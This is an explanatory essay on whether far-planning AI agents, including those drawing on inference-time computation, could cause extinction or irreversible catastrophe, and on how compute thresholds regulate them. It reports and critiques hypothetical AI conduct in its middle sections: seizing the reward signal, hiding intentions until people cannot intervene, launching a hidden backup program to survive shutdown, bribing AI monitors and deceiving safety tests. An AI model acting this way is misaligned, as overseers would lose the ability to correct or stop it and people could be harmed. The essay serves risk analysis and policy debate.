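# Could AI agents that plan far ahead, using extra computation at inference time, cause an irreversible global catastrophe?

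## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Many agents today run on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text and that produces its output a few letters at a time. Some researchers think agents could cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity would never recover if they became much better than people at planning far ahead. A newer version of this concern adds that the planning ability comes partly from training compute, the computation used to build a model, and partly from inference-time computation, which the finished model uses while it works on a task. A regulator who measures only training compute could therefore overlook an agent whose planning ability appears mostly while it runs.

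### Where the claim comes from

The newer version comes from Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, who wrote in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) that agents able to plan far ahead and act strategically "can pose significant risks of human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes". Osogami added that rules based on training compute are not enough for agents "whose capabilities arise primarily from inference-time computation", and proposed a cap on how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person's involvement. Osogami offered no new evidence that planning agents would be lethal, relying instead on earlier work, mainly by the computer scientist Michael K. Cohen.

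Cohen's argument dates from a 2022 paper in *AI Magazine* with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward". They argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably seize control of the signal that indicates how well it is doing. Cohen and Hutter explained the result to general readers the same year in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation. They wrote that deploying such an agent would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". They also tentatively suggested a ban, wherever people are present, on agents that "plan over the long term with extensive computation". They did not say whether they meant computation during training or afterwards.

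The claim depends heavily on the phrase "sufficiently advanced". In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen explained it as capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to. He does not expect human-level AI to be an existential danger, except by helping to create something stronger. The claim is therefore hard to test on present agents, because neither their failure to take over the world nor their misbehaviour settles whether it is true.

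By 2024 the argument had better-known backers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, extended it from agents that learn from reward to "long-term planning agents" in general, and proposed that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable ones. The article's definition came up in the Center for AI Policy's podcast interview *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating*: a long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

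An agent can meet that definition without planning well. Osogami uses the same term for agents that plan over long horizons "far more effectively than humans". The claim needs this stronger sense, because an agent that plans badly would threaten hardly anyone, even with a ten-year goal. Cohen said in the interview that some agents that fit the definition would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent". His concern is that nobody has a solid understanding of how to make them.

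Osogami differs from the *Science* article on how to measure dangerous capability. Osogami reads Cohen and colleagues as suggesting only one specific test, the amount of computation used in training. That amount is a poorer guide for models built to reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which developers have released since the article.

### Agents, reward and the planning horizon

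Osogami uses the usual textbook definition of "agent": anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Actions can include producing a word or moving a robotic arm, so a language model that can send commands to other software qualifies.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with a number called the reward, which is meant to be high when the agent does what its operators want. Cohen and Hutter trace the reinforcement learning problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients to cure as many as possible. Each choice of treatment is an action and each cure is a reward. The agent does not initially know which actions bring reward, so it has to experiment, which may mean giving the current patient the worse treatment to learn what will help later ones. How much it should experiment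 depends on how much of the future it takes into account, and with only one patient left it has no reason to experiment.

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it weighs the consequences of its actions when choosing among them. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates this with a dog. A dog that hears its name turns and runs for a reward a few moments away, but it plausibly does not act for goals months away, as a person does when working now for next year's holiday. Some planners look a fixed number of steps ahead, some look ahead until they reach a goal, however long that takes, and some plan on going on forever. The textbook calls an agent that looks only one step ahead "myopic". AI safety researchers use the word more loosely, for any agent whose training or design counts only the results within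 a short, fixed period.

In reinforcement learning the horizon usually enters through a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The agent chooses actions to make the discounted sum of its future rewards as large as possible. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, the sum from time *t* onward is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

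where *R* is the reward at each step. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, the one after that γ² times as much, and so on. With γ near 0 the agent is short-sighted, and with γ near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

Suppose the reward is 1 at every step forever. The discounted sum is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). This endless stream is therefore worth as much as 1/(1−γ) steps of undiscounted reward, and researchers commonly call this number the effective horizon. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 steps for γ = 0.9999, so a small increase in γ can lengthen the horizon a hundredfold.

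A reward's weight falls gradually with distance, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. At γ = 0.9999, the reward 1,000 steps away keeps 90%. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon" and uses "effective horizon" for the distance beyond which half the total weight remains, about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. His example is an agent with γ = 0.95, which will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

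One natural interpretation of γ, which Hutter gives in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is the agent's chance of surviving each step, so rewards it may not survive to collect count for less. Hutter acknowledges that this only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to choose the time scale. How long a planning horizon lasts also depends on the length of each step. At one step a second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours; at one step a day, they take about 27 years.

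An agent can have a long horizon and still be bad at long-range planning. When it must estimate how the world works from limited data, its errors accumulate as it looks further ahead, and it can do better by planning with a smaller discount factor γ than the one used to judge its results. In *POMRL* (2022), a study of agents that learn to plan across related tasks, the best horizon is the one that minimises the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it lengthens as the model improves.

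### How a language model uses computation while it works

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token requires a pass through the network. The simplest way to use more computation on a problem is therefore to let the model write more before it answers. In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps, each of which can build on the earlier ones. A model can also revise a finished answer, several times if needed.

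Another way is to make many attempts at the same query. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026), a paper on code generation, describes methods in which a model generates several candidate answers and a further procedure selects or combines them, for instance by taking the most frequent answer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of including at least one success. But the procedure still has to identify the right answer among the wrong ones, and if each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 100 attempts raise the chance to only about 1%.

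Tree search combines writing at length with trying alternatives. The system proposes several next steps, estimates how promising each is, extends the better ones and abandons the rest, much as a chess program explores moves. This comes closest to planning in the ordinary sense, because the system compares sequences of actions before committing to one.

Tool use lets a model interact with the world. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model decides what to do next. An agent may repeat this loop many times in one task, for example to search the web or run programs. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews and compares methods for using extra computation at inference time. Some of the systems it covers switch between answering directly and reasoning at greater length, depending on the problem.

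More computation does not reliably make a model more capable. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) tested methods that build each answer on earlier ones, across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark. In 53.8% of runs, the model began cycling through the same set of answers within four rounds. Their remedy cut that rate by 21.2 percentage points on average and produced more correct solutions than independent attempts with the same computation, so the problem seems to be partly a fixable flaw in the methods.

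### Long horizons, long tasks and long reasoning

Long reasoning, a long planning horizon and a long task are different things, though they are easy to confuse. A model may reason for a million tokens about a mathematical proof and still have a short planning horizon, because nothing that happens after it answers matters to its choice. The textbook's example of a planner with an infinite horizon is the part of a legged robot that keeps it from falling over, which never finishes its job and need not reason at length. An agent that spends a week translating an archive, one document at a time, has a long task, but it can choose every word without considering what will happen next month.

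A model's task time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, given as the time a skilled person would need. It measures ability, so a model could score highly on it and still have no aim that extends past the end of the task.

Osogami's claim holds only if reasoning at length gives agents the skill to carry out long plans, and some agents use that skill to pursue distant goals. Evidence that agents can reason for longer or complete longer tasks supports the first condition. It does little to show that agents will pursue distant goals, which Cohen's argument depends on.

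### What would count as irreversible

"Irreversible global catastrophe" covers several outcomes that need different arguments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. Extinction means that no human remains alive. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but have permanently lost the ability to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it. This could happen while people remain alive and even prosperous.

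A war or a failure of financial and communications networks could kill very large numbers of people and still fall outside all of these outcomes, if enough survives to rebuild from. Extinction is the hardest outcome to argue for because people live far apart and in very different circumstances, and the argument has to explain why people everywhere would fail to stop the catastrophe, adapt to it or simply survive it. Disempowerment doesn't require such an explanation and need not begin with a disaster, since people could hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. An argument for it does have to show that the handover would be permanent.

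Loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system, is a weaker notion than any of these because it can be limited to one system in one company for an afternoon. Cohen's 2022 argument extends to extinction, whereas Osogami's wording also allows for the other irreversible outcomes.

### The seven premises

Philosophers have set out related arguments as numbered premises. For example, *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is modelled on Joseph Carlsmith's premise-by-premise report on power-seeking AI. Neither Osogami nor Cohen sets out the claim about long-term planners this way, but it can be broken down into seven premises.

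1. Developers will build long-term planning agents.
2. Inference-time computation can supply much of these agents' ability.
3. Some of the agents will have misaligned long-term goals, that is, goals that differ from what their developers or users intended.
4. Such goals give an agent reason to seek control, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any further goal.
5. The agents could win against people, including people with other AI systems on their side.
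6. Tests and oversight would not stop the agents in time.
7. The result would be global and irreversible.

Premise 2 is the only premise that the older claim doesn't need. If inference-time computation added little, Osogami's case against relying on training compute would weaken, but developers might still build dangerous planners through training alone, and Cohen's 2022 argument would be unaffected. Anyone who thinks that extra computation soon stops helping disputes this premise.

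Some people dispute premise 1 because they think that systems with short horizons, or with no goals of their own, can do most of the useful work. Their view also bears on premise 3, since a system without long-term goals cannot have misaligned ones. Others dispute premise 3 directly, by denying that training an agent on reward makes it pursue reward. An agent trained to play chess, for example, might just try to win, and receive reward as a result. In his essay, Cohen accepts this about chess but argues that in an unfamiliar setting an agent can do well only by working out where reward comes from.

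The philosopher David Thorstad is among the critics of premise 4. His paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to recent attempts to prove mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. If the challenges succeed, the premise loses its formal support, though it could still be true of the agents that companies build.

Some people reject premise 5, arguing that planning far ahead gives no decisive advantage because the world is too hard to predict or because defenders would also have capable AI. On premise 6, some people trust evaluation and monitoring. Others, including Cohen, expect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, to make the results unreliable. Cohen argues that an agent that knows it must pass a test before deployment has every reason to pass. Someone can accept that AI agents could do enormous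 damage but reject premise 7 because they expect humanity to recover.

The claim needs every premise except the second, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who gave each of those six premises a probability of 80%, supposing the earlier ones hold, would give all six together a probability of about 26%; at 90% each, it would be 53%. In his essay, Cohen instead lists the ways humanity might survive and gives each a probability that he describes as biased towards optimism. These add up to 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Of those 61 percentage points, 48 come from people actively preventing anyone from deploying the dangerous kind of AI, and only 10 from the possibility that the assumptions of the 2022 paper reliably fail.

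## The case that long-term planners would take control

People reward an agent to tell it that something about the world is good, but the agent receives only the reward and has to infer what it was for. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that the agent can always suppose that the sending of the reward was itself the good thing. No observation can refute this hypothesis, and an agent that accepts it has reason to take over the machinery that issues the reward.

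Cohen later went through the steps in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and, at greater length, in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

### The box and the camera

The argument's main example assumes away every difficulty except this one. Suppose someone owns a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always an accurate measure of how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The obvious way to use the box is to point a camera at the display, run software that reads the number, and give that number to an agent as its reward. The agent can then learn which actions raise the number.

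One of the podcast's hosts asked why nobody could simply instruct the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that an instruction is a string of text, and that he had seen no convincing way to turn it into a program that picks actions as the writer intended. Today's language models do act on written instructions, but partly because developers rewarded them for it during training. People or software had to issue those rewards through some physical process, so the difficulty also arises in training.

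After a while the agent has a record of its actions and rewards, and at least two hypotheses explain it. Reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera captures. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal hypotheses, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so the record fits both hypotheses equally well.

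The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. It receives a reward of 1, which rules out the distal hypothesis, under which the reward would be 0.6. Every version of this test will rule out the distal hypothesis, because every reward has to reach the agent through the camera.

### The six assumptions

Getting from the sheet of paper to a catastrophe takes six assumptions, which are narrower than the seven premises of the overall claim.

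Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that talks to a depressed patient. It could hardly outperform a human therapist without being at least as good at guessing what causes the depression and what might relieve it.

Assumption 2 is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing what it would gain by learning more against what it would lose. It shouldn't test two hypotheses if one is a billion times more likely than the other and only five rewards are left to collect. It should test them if they are about equally likely, it would lose little by testing, and many rewards lie ahead. Cohen thinks some possible agents would behave differently. He has designed one, on paper, that judges each plan by the worst outcome any of its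 plausible hypotheses predicts, and so avoids trying anything very new.

Assumption 3 is that the agent has no large bias towards the distal hypothesis before it looks at the evidence. This fails for a chess program, because "the world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a far simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. But an agent that does economically useful work in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to what it already represents.

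Assumption 4 is that the agent can run the test without giving up much. Cohen puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts this, because they would be claiming that a very capable agent could not think of any such experiment.

An agent that satisfies these four assumptions will run the test and conclude that what matters is the number the camera sees. The remaining two assumptions concern its power to act on that conclusion. Assumption 5 is that an achievement is probably possible for an agent with a wide enough range of actions if people cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules it out. Here, the achievement is lasting control of the reward against human opposition. The range of actions might not need to be very wide. Cohen's essay mentions a 2002 role-play in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and persuaded two of three people to give it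 more freedom to act, though all three had expected to refuse. Three games in which a human played the AI are weak evidence about machines, but they make it harder to dismiss an agent because it can only talk.

Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at a game, if winning is possible. Here, the game is a contest for control of resources and infrastructure. Cohen says this amounts to claiming that "dangerous AI" is a coherent idea, which makes the assumption close to true by definition. Someone who doubts that machines will ever outplay humanity should therefore question whether anyone will build such an agent.

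Cohen considers assumptions 2, 3 and 4 the most likely to fail. His odds for each are deliberately optimistic and suppose that at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid the problem. He gives a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of the agents, but only a 5% chance that it fails for 90%. For assumptions 3 and 4, he puts the chance of failure for 90% of agents at 3% each. The 90% figures matter more because a single agent that satisfied all six assumptions could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so an assumption that fails for only half the agents offers little protection.

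### From a sheet of paper to a shortage of food

An agent rewarded through a camera could tape a sheet of paper over the lens and get maximal reward until somebody noticed and switched it off. An agent that counts rewards far into the future would do better by doing nothing suspicious until people can no longer intervene, then securing the camera, the computer and their power supply.

One of the podcast's hosts suggested to Cohen that it would be easier for the agent to hack its own computer and set the memory cell that holds the reward to its maximum. Cohen agreed that this would be the best action under some hypotheses, but said the agent would still expect people to find the altered machine and shut it down, so it would have to take control as well. He doubts that the argument applies to agents that are only somewhat advanced, because people would switch them off if they did anything that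 looked bad but fell short of a takeover.

Once the agent holds the signal, it can improve only its chance of keeping it. A comet might hit the building, or people might regroup. In Cohen's illustration, an agent that can cut the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million will do so, because its objective gives it no reason to conserve resources. He told the Center for AI Policy that the chance never reaches zero and that there is always some way to lower it by using more energy. People want some of that energy to grow food, so the argument ends in extinction even if the agent isn't hostile. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the paper for general readers, also ends with the agent outcompeting people for energy and leaving none for agriculture.

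This last step is less secure than the ones before it. Using energy has no downside in itself for the agent, so a minute gain in safety can justify using an enormous amount, but only if obtaining the energy doesn't create more danger than it removes. Cohen argues that the agent would not tinker with its own hardware because doing something unprecedented is less attractive when things are already going extremely well. A struggle with eight billion people over their power stations would also be unprecedented. For this step to hold, the agent has to be so far ahead that the struggle carries almost no risk for it, which is a stronger condition than being able to win.

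### What a longer horizon changes

An agent that seizes control of its reward signal loses reward at first and gains more later, so whether a takeover is worthwhile can depend on how far ahead the agent plans. As an invented example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.8 per step for doing its job and would receive the maximum of 1 per step if it controlled the signal. Suppose also that a takeover always succeeds and takes 5 steps, during which the agent receives nothing. Over a horizon of *H* steps, doing the job yields a total reward of 0.8*H*, and the takeover yields *H* − 5.

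An agent that looks 10 steps ahead keeps working, because it gets 8 from its job and 5 from the takeover. An agent that looks 10,000 steps ahead prefers the takeover, which gives it 9,995 compared with 8,000 from the job. The two options are equal at 25 steps. Replacing the sharp cutoff with a discount factor leads to the same choices. At γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of 10 steps, the job is worth 8 and the takeover about 5.9. At γ = 0.9999, the job is worth 8,000 and the takeover about 9,995.

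A slower takeover needs a longer horizon. If it lasts *k* steps, the agent gains only if

$$H - k > 0.8H, \quad\text{that is,}\quad H > 5k$$

so a takeover that lasts 1,000 steps pays only for an agent that looks more than 5,000 steps ahead.

Now suppose the takeover succeeds with probability *p*, and that if it fails, people shut the agent down and it earns nothing more. The agent then gains only if *p*(*H* − *k*) exceeds 0.8*H*. With the 5-step takeover and a horizon of 10,000 steps, it needs a success rate just over 80%, and no longer horizon brings the requirement below 80%. If honest work paid only 0.3 per step, a success rate a little over 30% would be enough. A long horizon therefore makes an agent willing to wait for the benefit but doesn't raise its chance of success, which depends on how capable it is. Whether that chance is high enough to justify an attempt depends on how much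 the agent can earn through honest work.

Cohen discusses short horizons under assumption 4, because an experiment uses up a larger share of the time a short-sighted agent cares about. He finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour would be dangerous. But he warns that if the agent relies on a clock to know when its hour is up, and could break the clock in an hour and a half, people should ask how long it takes to break a clock, not how long it takes to conquer the world.

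### Overseers and off-switches

Cohen thinks that using other AI systems to watch the dangerous one would fail if the watchers also maximise reward over the long term. The most capable agent could offer to set the watchers' rewards to the maximum and keep them there if they raise no alarm, and people could not match that offer. Two equally capable agents would have similar reasons to cooperate, since a single defence against comets, for example, would protect both their rewards. Cohen also doubts that giving the agents opposite goals would solve the problem. He compares it to having two people shoot basketballs at one hoop from opposite sides and hoping that the balls collide over it every time.

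To accept the offer, a weaker agent would need some reason to expect the stronger one to keep its side of the deal after the takeover, when the stronger agent no longer needs anyone's silence. Cohen treats acceptance as obvious and doesn't give that reason. He makes an exception for systems trained to imitate people. A chain of imitated humans who check one another would behave more like a human organisation as the imitation improved, and he would welcome such a chain.

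Cohen also thinks that having a person approve every action adds little, because an agent that hopes to gain power already has to avoid actions that look suspicious. Cohen sees a similar weakness in an off-switch. Even an agent designed to ignore the possibility that someone will press the switch can still prepare for a power cut or a bomb by starting a second program elsewhere that guards the reward on its own. Pressing the switch then stops the original agent but leaves the second program running.

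### From reward to any long-term goal

In their *Science* article, Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents of every kind have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. Whatever an agent's goal for twenty years from now, it is less likely to achieve it if somebody switches it off next week.

The wider argument covers more systems, but it doesn't explain why an agent would have a bad goal. The story of the box and the camera does, by showing how an agent given a flawless measure of human welfare ends up wanting a number. The wider argument gives an agent a reason to resist interference but leaves open what the agent wants. This matters because an agent with a good goal might seek power too. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen said that an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might do so to make quite sure that everything goes well. With a perfect box,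 that would be good by stipulation. To reach a catastrophe, the wider argument therefore needs separate grounds for thinking that the goals will be bad. It also needs the link from goals to power to hold for many kinds of goals, which is the question that power-seeking theorems address.

The article's view of testing has influenced the policy debate more than its account of goals. Cohen and colleagues hold that tests of sufficiently capable planners are unlikely to uncover these tendencies, and that regulation has to allow for systems nobody can safely test. Cohen explained the problem in the Center for AI Policy interview. Testers can give an agent a real opportunity to escape, but it might take it. A fake opportunity inside a sealed environment works if the agent is fooled, but an agent that sees through it will behave well until its release. Cohen added that researchers could publish hundreds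 of papers over several years showing that the method works on the best agents of the day, and still learn nothing about the first agent able to recognise a test.

That claim is too strong if applied to all testing, because a test that catches an agent trying to escape is informative even if many other agents would have passed it. The dilemma does undermine the reassurance a passed test gives, since a safe agent and a patient, deceptive one would both pass. How early this problem arises depends on when agents can tell tests from real use, which experiments can measure.

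The dilemma also applies only to tests of behaviour. Cohen sees some hope in tools that read an agent's internal predictions. Suppose the operators never issue a reward above 0.9. If the agent's internal model predicts rewards of 1 after some planned course of action, the agent expects to have seized control of the reward signal, and the operators can shut it down before it acts. They would be left with what he calls "the ashes of a supercomputer" rather than a safe agent, but researchers could change the design and try again. The method fails if anyone trains the agent to avoid setting off the alarm, because the agent then has reason to take as much reward as it can while staying below the threshold.

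Because neither kind of behavioural test is conclusive, Cohen and colleagues would back their proposed ban with strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents. They also discuss mandatory reporting. In the interview, Cohen said the core of such a law would be a definition of these agents and limits on some proxy measures of capability, above which nobody could develop one. Governments would relax the rules as the science improved. He accepted that the law would also cover some harmless systems.

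### Does reward become the goal?

The best-known objection is to the start of the argument. In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward may determine which habits a system ends up with without becoming something the system seeks. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea explained the objection by comparing the system in Cohen's argument to a dog that learns tricks because it wants treats, and might therefore raid the cupboard. But training may be more like breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter. After many generations, the dogs perform well without ever knowing about treats.

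Cohen's main answer is another thought experiment, in which an agent plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the early rounds of each game to find out what raises the score and the later rounds to raise it. No habit fixed in advance will be enough, because the goal changes with every game. So a competent agent has to treat some of its observations as evidence about what it should be doing, and those observations reach it through a physical channel that it could interfere with. This evidence need not be called reward. For a chatbot, it might be a user saying "perfect, that's great", which would give the chatbot an incentive to tamper with the microphone.

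The objectors can accept nearly all of this. Someone who plays a video game for the challenge uses the score to learn how to win, but has no interest in editing the console's memory to show a higher one. Cohen would describe this player as believing that reward comes only from winning fairly, and he says the two descriptions mean the same thing. If so, the disagreement is about assumption 3, specifically whether training produces agents with a strong built-in preference for the intended goal over the signal used to measure it.

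Cohen compares an agent that rules out the proximal hypothesis to a dogmatic person, and argues that dogmatism generally makes people less competent. This argument works well against an agent with false beliefs, but much less well against one that knows tampering would raise the number and doesn't care, because that agent has made no mistake about the facts.

Both sides cite humans as evidence. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow, acts only on what has actually happened, and has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. He argues that a training algorithm with a good model of the world could test an agent in imagined situations and correct it in advance. People also don't devote their lives to stimulating the brain's reward chemistry. Cohen answers that many human desires are innate, and that creatures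 whose goals don't come from reinforcement have no reason to pursue it at all costs.

In that second answer, he concedes more than he seems to intend. Language models also get much of their character from the text they learn to imitate before reinforcement learning begins, rather than from reward. If innate drives explain why people don't chase dopamine, imitation might similarly keep a language model from chasing reward. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether that influence survives heavy reinforcement learning.

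Even if Turner's side is right, that would not make long-term planners safe. An agent with a distant goal other than reward would still have a reason to take control of the reward signal, because further training could replace that goal. People trying to correct it would face the same resistance as they would from Cohen's agent, even though it would be protecting its goal rather than its reward.

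### How well language models fit

Cohen's argument is about agents that learn from reward as they act. He regards a language model trained only on text as an imitator with no incentive to gain power, and thinks reinforcement learning gives it one. He told the Center for AI Policy that chatbots were "a bit of a kind of unholy hybrid" because they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitation. Models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 get much more of their ability from reinforcement learning, so that description now fits less well.

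Assumption 1 is the easiest to accept, because coding agents routinely form and test hypotheses about unfamiliar software. Assumptions 5 and 6 depend on how capable an agent is and what it can access. The training method doesn't directly affect either assumption.

Assumption 2 depends largely on how closely developers keep the finished model to the original imitator. A common technique penalises the model during reinforcement learning for drifting from what the imitator would have written. Cohen thinks a careful version could be a path to safety, because it would heavily penalise plainly inhuman bids for power. He sees a weakness in unfamiliar situations, where the imitator cannot confidently predict what a person would do and so treats many different outputs as plausible. The model can then pick whichever of them best serves its goal. He also noted in his essay that OpenAI set the penalty's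 strength to get the best performance, and took this as a sign that developers would weaken it as reinforcement learning improved.

Pretraining on text gives reasons both to doubt and to accept assumption 3. A model that has read a great deal about what people want from a task may default to the intended goal. But it has also read about graders, test scripts and memory, so it can very easily represent the idea that its reward comes from a piece of software. Cohen stresses only the second effect.

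Assumption 4 fits worst. Training software usually computes the reward after the model has finished an attempt, then uses it to adjust the model's internal settings. The model never sees the reward itself. After release, most models get no reward at all. Cohen concedes that an agent that no longer sees rewards cannot test the two hypotheses against each other, and that he should have listed the possibility of such a test as a separate assumption. Without a test, the agent would have to hedge. In the story of the box, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, and would also try to raise the number on the box by making the world better.

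Two things narrow this gap. First, an agent working on a long task sees signals that stand in for success, such as the result of a test it ran or a message from a satisfied user, and it can interfere with them. Second, Cohen expects continual learning to be so useful that few developers will give it up without a good reason. An agent that kept learning from reward while in use could run the experiment with the sheet of paper.

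## The case that inference-time computation adds to the danger

Cohen's argument applies whether an agent's planning ability comes from training or from computation at inference time. Osogami argues for new rules to cover inference-time computation because existing thresholds count only the computation used in training. Longer computation may also add to the danger, because an agent that makes many attempts, or picks the best of many plans, is more likely to come across a harmful plan.

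### What compute thresholds count

The main threshold now in force is in the European Union's AI Act. Under the current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and keep track of serious incidents. Osogami estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, multiplying its 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by its 15 trillion training tokens and then by six.

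In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European and American thresholds with Britain's emerging rules and found that none attaches any obligation to inference. *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk), an explanatory passage in the European law, counts the computation that developers use to improve a model "prior to deployment", including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The total does not include computation that a customer uses later, even if the customer lets the model reason a thousand times longer.

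The gap in Europe is narrower than this suggests. The threshold only creates a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it based on its capabilities. The recital lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice calls for testers to draw out a covered model's full ability, for example by adapting the computation it may use during the test. Osogami points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't explicitly mention existential risk, but the European Commission does count loss of control over a model as a systemic risk. European regulators could therefore act against a dangerous planner below the threshold, but nothing would bring it to their attention automatically.

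The threshold also covers more models as computation gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but it would also allow more models that rely on inference-time computation to fall below it.

### How much training inference can replace

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated how much inference compute can substitute for training compute. Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is most efficient usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These figures are rough because they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure this tradeoff.

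*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report by an Oxford researcher, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference. Regulators would treat the two models very differently, even though in this example they can do the same work.

One possible remedy is to count both kinds of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms as a better, though still imperfect, proxy for capability:

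$$\text{capability} \approx a \log_{10} C_{\text{training}} + b \log_{10} C_{\text{inference}}$$

In Ord's example, four factors of ten in inference make up for three in training, so *b* would be three quarters of *a*. In Pistillo and Villalobos's figures, the ratio of *b* to *a* is between 0.67 and 1 for the smaller increase in inference, and between 0.5 and 0.8 for the larger one. If those ranges are about right, each further factor of ten helps less, and no fixed pair of weights will fit every increase. Ord adds that performance often reaches a plateau after a few factors of ten, beyond which more computation of the same kind doesn't help.

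DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of a leading model that falls below the European threshold. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi estimates its training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the threshold, and notes that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that the threshold can miss a leading model. It is weaker evidence that inference-time computation explains the miss, because DeepSeek also trained the model to reason well, and more efficient training alone would let a developer build a more capable model with fewer operations.

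### Why Osogami rejects a limit on inference compute

Osogami gives four reasons why a threshold for inference compute would not solve the problem. The first is that scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from the computation it uses, are much less developed for inference. Researchers have studied only a few ways of using extra computation, and the gain depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. More research could weaken this reason.

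Second, several people can run the same agent in parallel, possibly without knowing about one another. Each run might stay below a limit, but together the runs might have a good chance of finding what a single much longer run would find.

Third, it is often unclear where one run ends. An agent can store its results and use them next week, or another agent can retrieve them without knowing how much computation they took. To count that computation, a regulator would have to trace the history of every useful result.

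The fourth reason is continual learning. An agent might find a good sequence of steps by search and then train its own language model to produce that sequence directly. Repeating it would then take very little computation, so the agent's measured inference computation would fall even as its ability rose. And if the European rule counts only computation done before deployment, an agent that keeps learning afterwards could exceed its official training total.

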